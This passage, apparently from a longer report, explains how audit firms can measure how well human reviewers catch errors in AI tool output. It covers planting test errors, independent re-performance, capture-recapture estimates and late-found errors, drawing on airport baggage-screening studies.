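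The benefit didn't extend to other targets. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the extra displays contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. In a later version, 80% of the extra displays contained one letter and 20% the other. Students' catch rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the more common letter and from 66.9% to 69.9% for the less common one, though the smaller rise could be chance. In another experiment, eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter the researchers had planted most often, which may explain the difference.

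The participants were students looking at simple letters. Becker and colleagues also cite research in which detection rates rose at airports that adopted planted images, compared with airports that hadn't. This evidence is closer to real work, but the airports may have differed in other ways. Much of the data on screeners' performance is classified, so outsiders can't easily check the size of the benefit.

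The American experience also shows that a firm can collect these results for years without learning much. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which checks the work of federal agencies, found in *Aviation Security* (2016) that airports' reports of planted-image results were incomplete in every year from 2009 to 2014, partly because of incompatible software. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which had taken over screening, hadn't analysed the results nationally. When it did, it concluded in 2017 that planted images kept screeners alert but didn't provide the information it needed to design training.

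In 2015 the TSA decided that earlier results from one of its covert testing programmes were unreliable and had probably made screeners look better than they were. It hired a contractor to run independent validation tests. An audit firm should likewise have someone outside the audit team plant the errors and count how many are caught.

### Planting errors in an audit

Even at airports, it is hard to make planted threats look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found that about one in six planted images looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at a different angle from everything else in the tray. This made threats slightly easier to spot. They estimate that without the badly aligned images, the miss rate at the airport would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

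Audit firms could easily plant errors that are too obvious. A reviewer would quickly spot a £1.2 million loan that has become £12 million, but a model is more likely to give last year's figure or describe a condition of the loan slightly too generously. The best source of planted errors is a list of mistakes that the tool has actually made. The list should include omissions, which a firm can plant by deleting a relevant point from a summary. The firm also needs to add to the list regularly, because reviewers will tell one another about the clever errors.

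Planted errors are harder to remove from an audit than from an airport scan. A fictional gun disappears at the press of a button, but a colleague may copy a false repayment date into another working paper before anyone reveals that it was planted. The safest approach is to plant errors in copies of completed audits, but reviewers then know they are being tested and will probably be more careful than usual.

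To measure how carefully reviewers normally check AI output, the firm has to plant errors in live work. It should change only the AI output, never the client's documents, and reveal the error as soon as the reviewer has approved or rejected the output. Nobody else should be able to use that output until then. The software should also prevent anyone from signing off the audit while any planted error remains on the secret list.

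After learning that an error was planted, the reviewer should get the original output and review it again. The airport studied by Buser and colleagues similarly required screeners who found a fictional threat to examine the same image without it. Otherwise, a screener may assume the bag is safe because the only threat they found was fake. A reviewer who has just found a planted error might relax in the same way and miss a real one.

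The students had difficulty with the letter they saw less often, which suggests another risk. If a firm plants only wrong figures, reviewers may get better at checking figures but still overlook missing clauses. Their measured catch rate would rise even though they were no better at finding the kinds of error the firm never planted.

### Having someone redo a sample

In independent re-performance, a second person does the task from the source documents without seeing the AI output or the first reviewer's notes, and the firm then compares the results. This takes more time than planting errors, but it reveals mistakes the tool actually makes, including kinds nobody thought to plant.

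The sample should be random and include outputs that reviewers approved without changes. Even so, it may contain very few errors. Suppose a tool gets 2% of outputs wrong, and a second person redoes 200 approved outputs and finds no errors. Up to about 1.5% of approved outputs could still be wrong, so reviewers might be catching anywhere from a quarter to all of the tool's errors.

If two people independently review the same outputs, the firm can estimate how many errors both of them missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 30 errors and the other finds 24, and 18 of these are the same. The first reviewer found 18 of the second reviewer's 24 errors, or 75%. If the first reviewer also found 75% of all the errors, there must be

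30 × 24 / 18 = 40

errors in total. Together the reviewers found 30 + 24 − 18, or 36, so about four remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. With numbers this small, chance alone could move the estimate of 40 by about five either way.

The calculation assumes that one reviewer finding an error doesn't change the chance that the other finds it, but reviewers often miss the same kinds of errors. Suppose there are another ten errors in a type of lease clause that neither reviewer knows how to check. The true total is now 50, but the reviewers still find 30 and 24 errors, with 18 in common, so the formula still gives 40. The firm thinks it missed four errors when it missed 14, and that the first reviewer caught 75% of the errors when the real share was 60%.

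The same thing happens, less dramatically, whenever some errors are easy for everyone and others are hard for everyone. Both reviewers find the easy ones, the overlap is large and the estimate comes out too low. Two people with the same training are likely to have this problem, and so are two AI models. It is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum. (The opposite can happen if one reviewer concentrates on figures and the other on wording. They will then find few of the same errors, and the estimate will be too high.)

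Letting the second reviewer see the first's notes makes the result look even better, because the second can copy errors the first found. If copying raised the overlap from 18 to 22, the formula would give about 33 errors in total, and the reviewers, having found 32, would seem to have missed almost none.

A firm can test whether two reviewers share blind spots by planting errors in outputs that both of them check. If both miss the same planted errors far more often than they would by chance, they probably miss similar real errors too.

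### Errors found later

Some errors surface after the review, when the client complains, next year's team compares the figures or an inspector reads the file. These are real mistakes that got through the firm's process, so each is worth tracing to find out who reviewed the output and what they compared it with.

They are a poor basis for a catch rate, though, because some errors are still undiscovered, as in breast screening. If reviewers caught 40 errors last year and five more have come to light since, the catch rate seems to be 89%, but if another 20 are still undiscovered, it is really 62%. A firm could also raise its apparent catch rate by searching less thoroughly for errors its reviewers missed.

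A rise in late errors can therefore be a good sign. If a firm starts encouraging staff to report mistakes, the number of known errors should go up even if the reviews haven't become any worse. Two years can be compared only if people looked about equally hard for errors in both. The results also arrive slowly, and by the time an inspector finds an error, the firm may have replaced the tool that made it.

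### Changing the amount of checking

The results matter only if the firm is prepared to act on them. In the earlier example, where 2% of contract extractions were wrong, a £40 check that caught 70% of errors prevented £70 of losses on average. With a catch rate of 56% or 81%, the ends of the interval, it would prevent £56 or £81. Both are more than £40, so checking every extraction is worthwhile, and the firm doesn't need to plant another 150 errors to get a more precise answer.

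At an error rate of 1%, each check prevents about £28 to £40 in losses, on average, and the firm could reasonably move to checking a sample. It should estimate the error rate from re-performance rather than the change rate, because inattentive reviewers miss errors and would make the tool look more accurate than it is.

An average catch rate can hide which kinds of error reviewers miss. Suppose the 50 planted errors were 25 wrong figures and 25 missing clauses, and reviewers caught 24 of the figures but only 11 of the clauses. More of the same checking would catch at most one more wrong figure and probably few more missing clauses. To catch more missing clauses, the firm should change the method, perhaps by having reviewers list the clauses they expect to find before they open the summary.

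The firm should then plant errors again to see whether the new method works. The AFM suggests comparing two versions of a tool when a firm updates it, and a firm could compare two review methods the same way. It could randomly assign reviewers to the old or new method and give both groups the same planted errors. It shouldn't judge the result too early, because even a difference as large as 42 catches out of 50 with the new method and 35 out of 50 with the old could be luck.

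If reviewers miss many planted errors and re-performance also finds many real ones, the firm should stop relying on the tool for that task until it has fixed the tool or the review. It should also recheck finished work. If it estimates that nine errors got through, it should look for them, starting with the audits where they could do the most damage.
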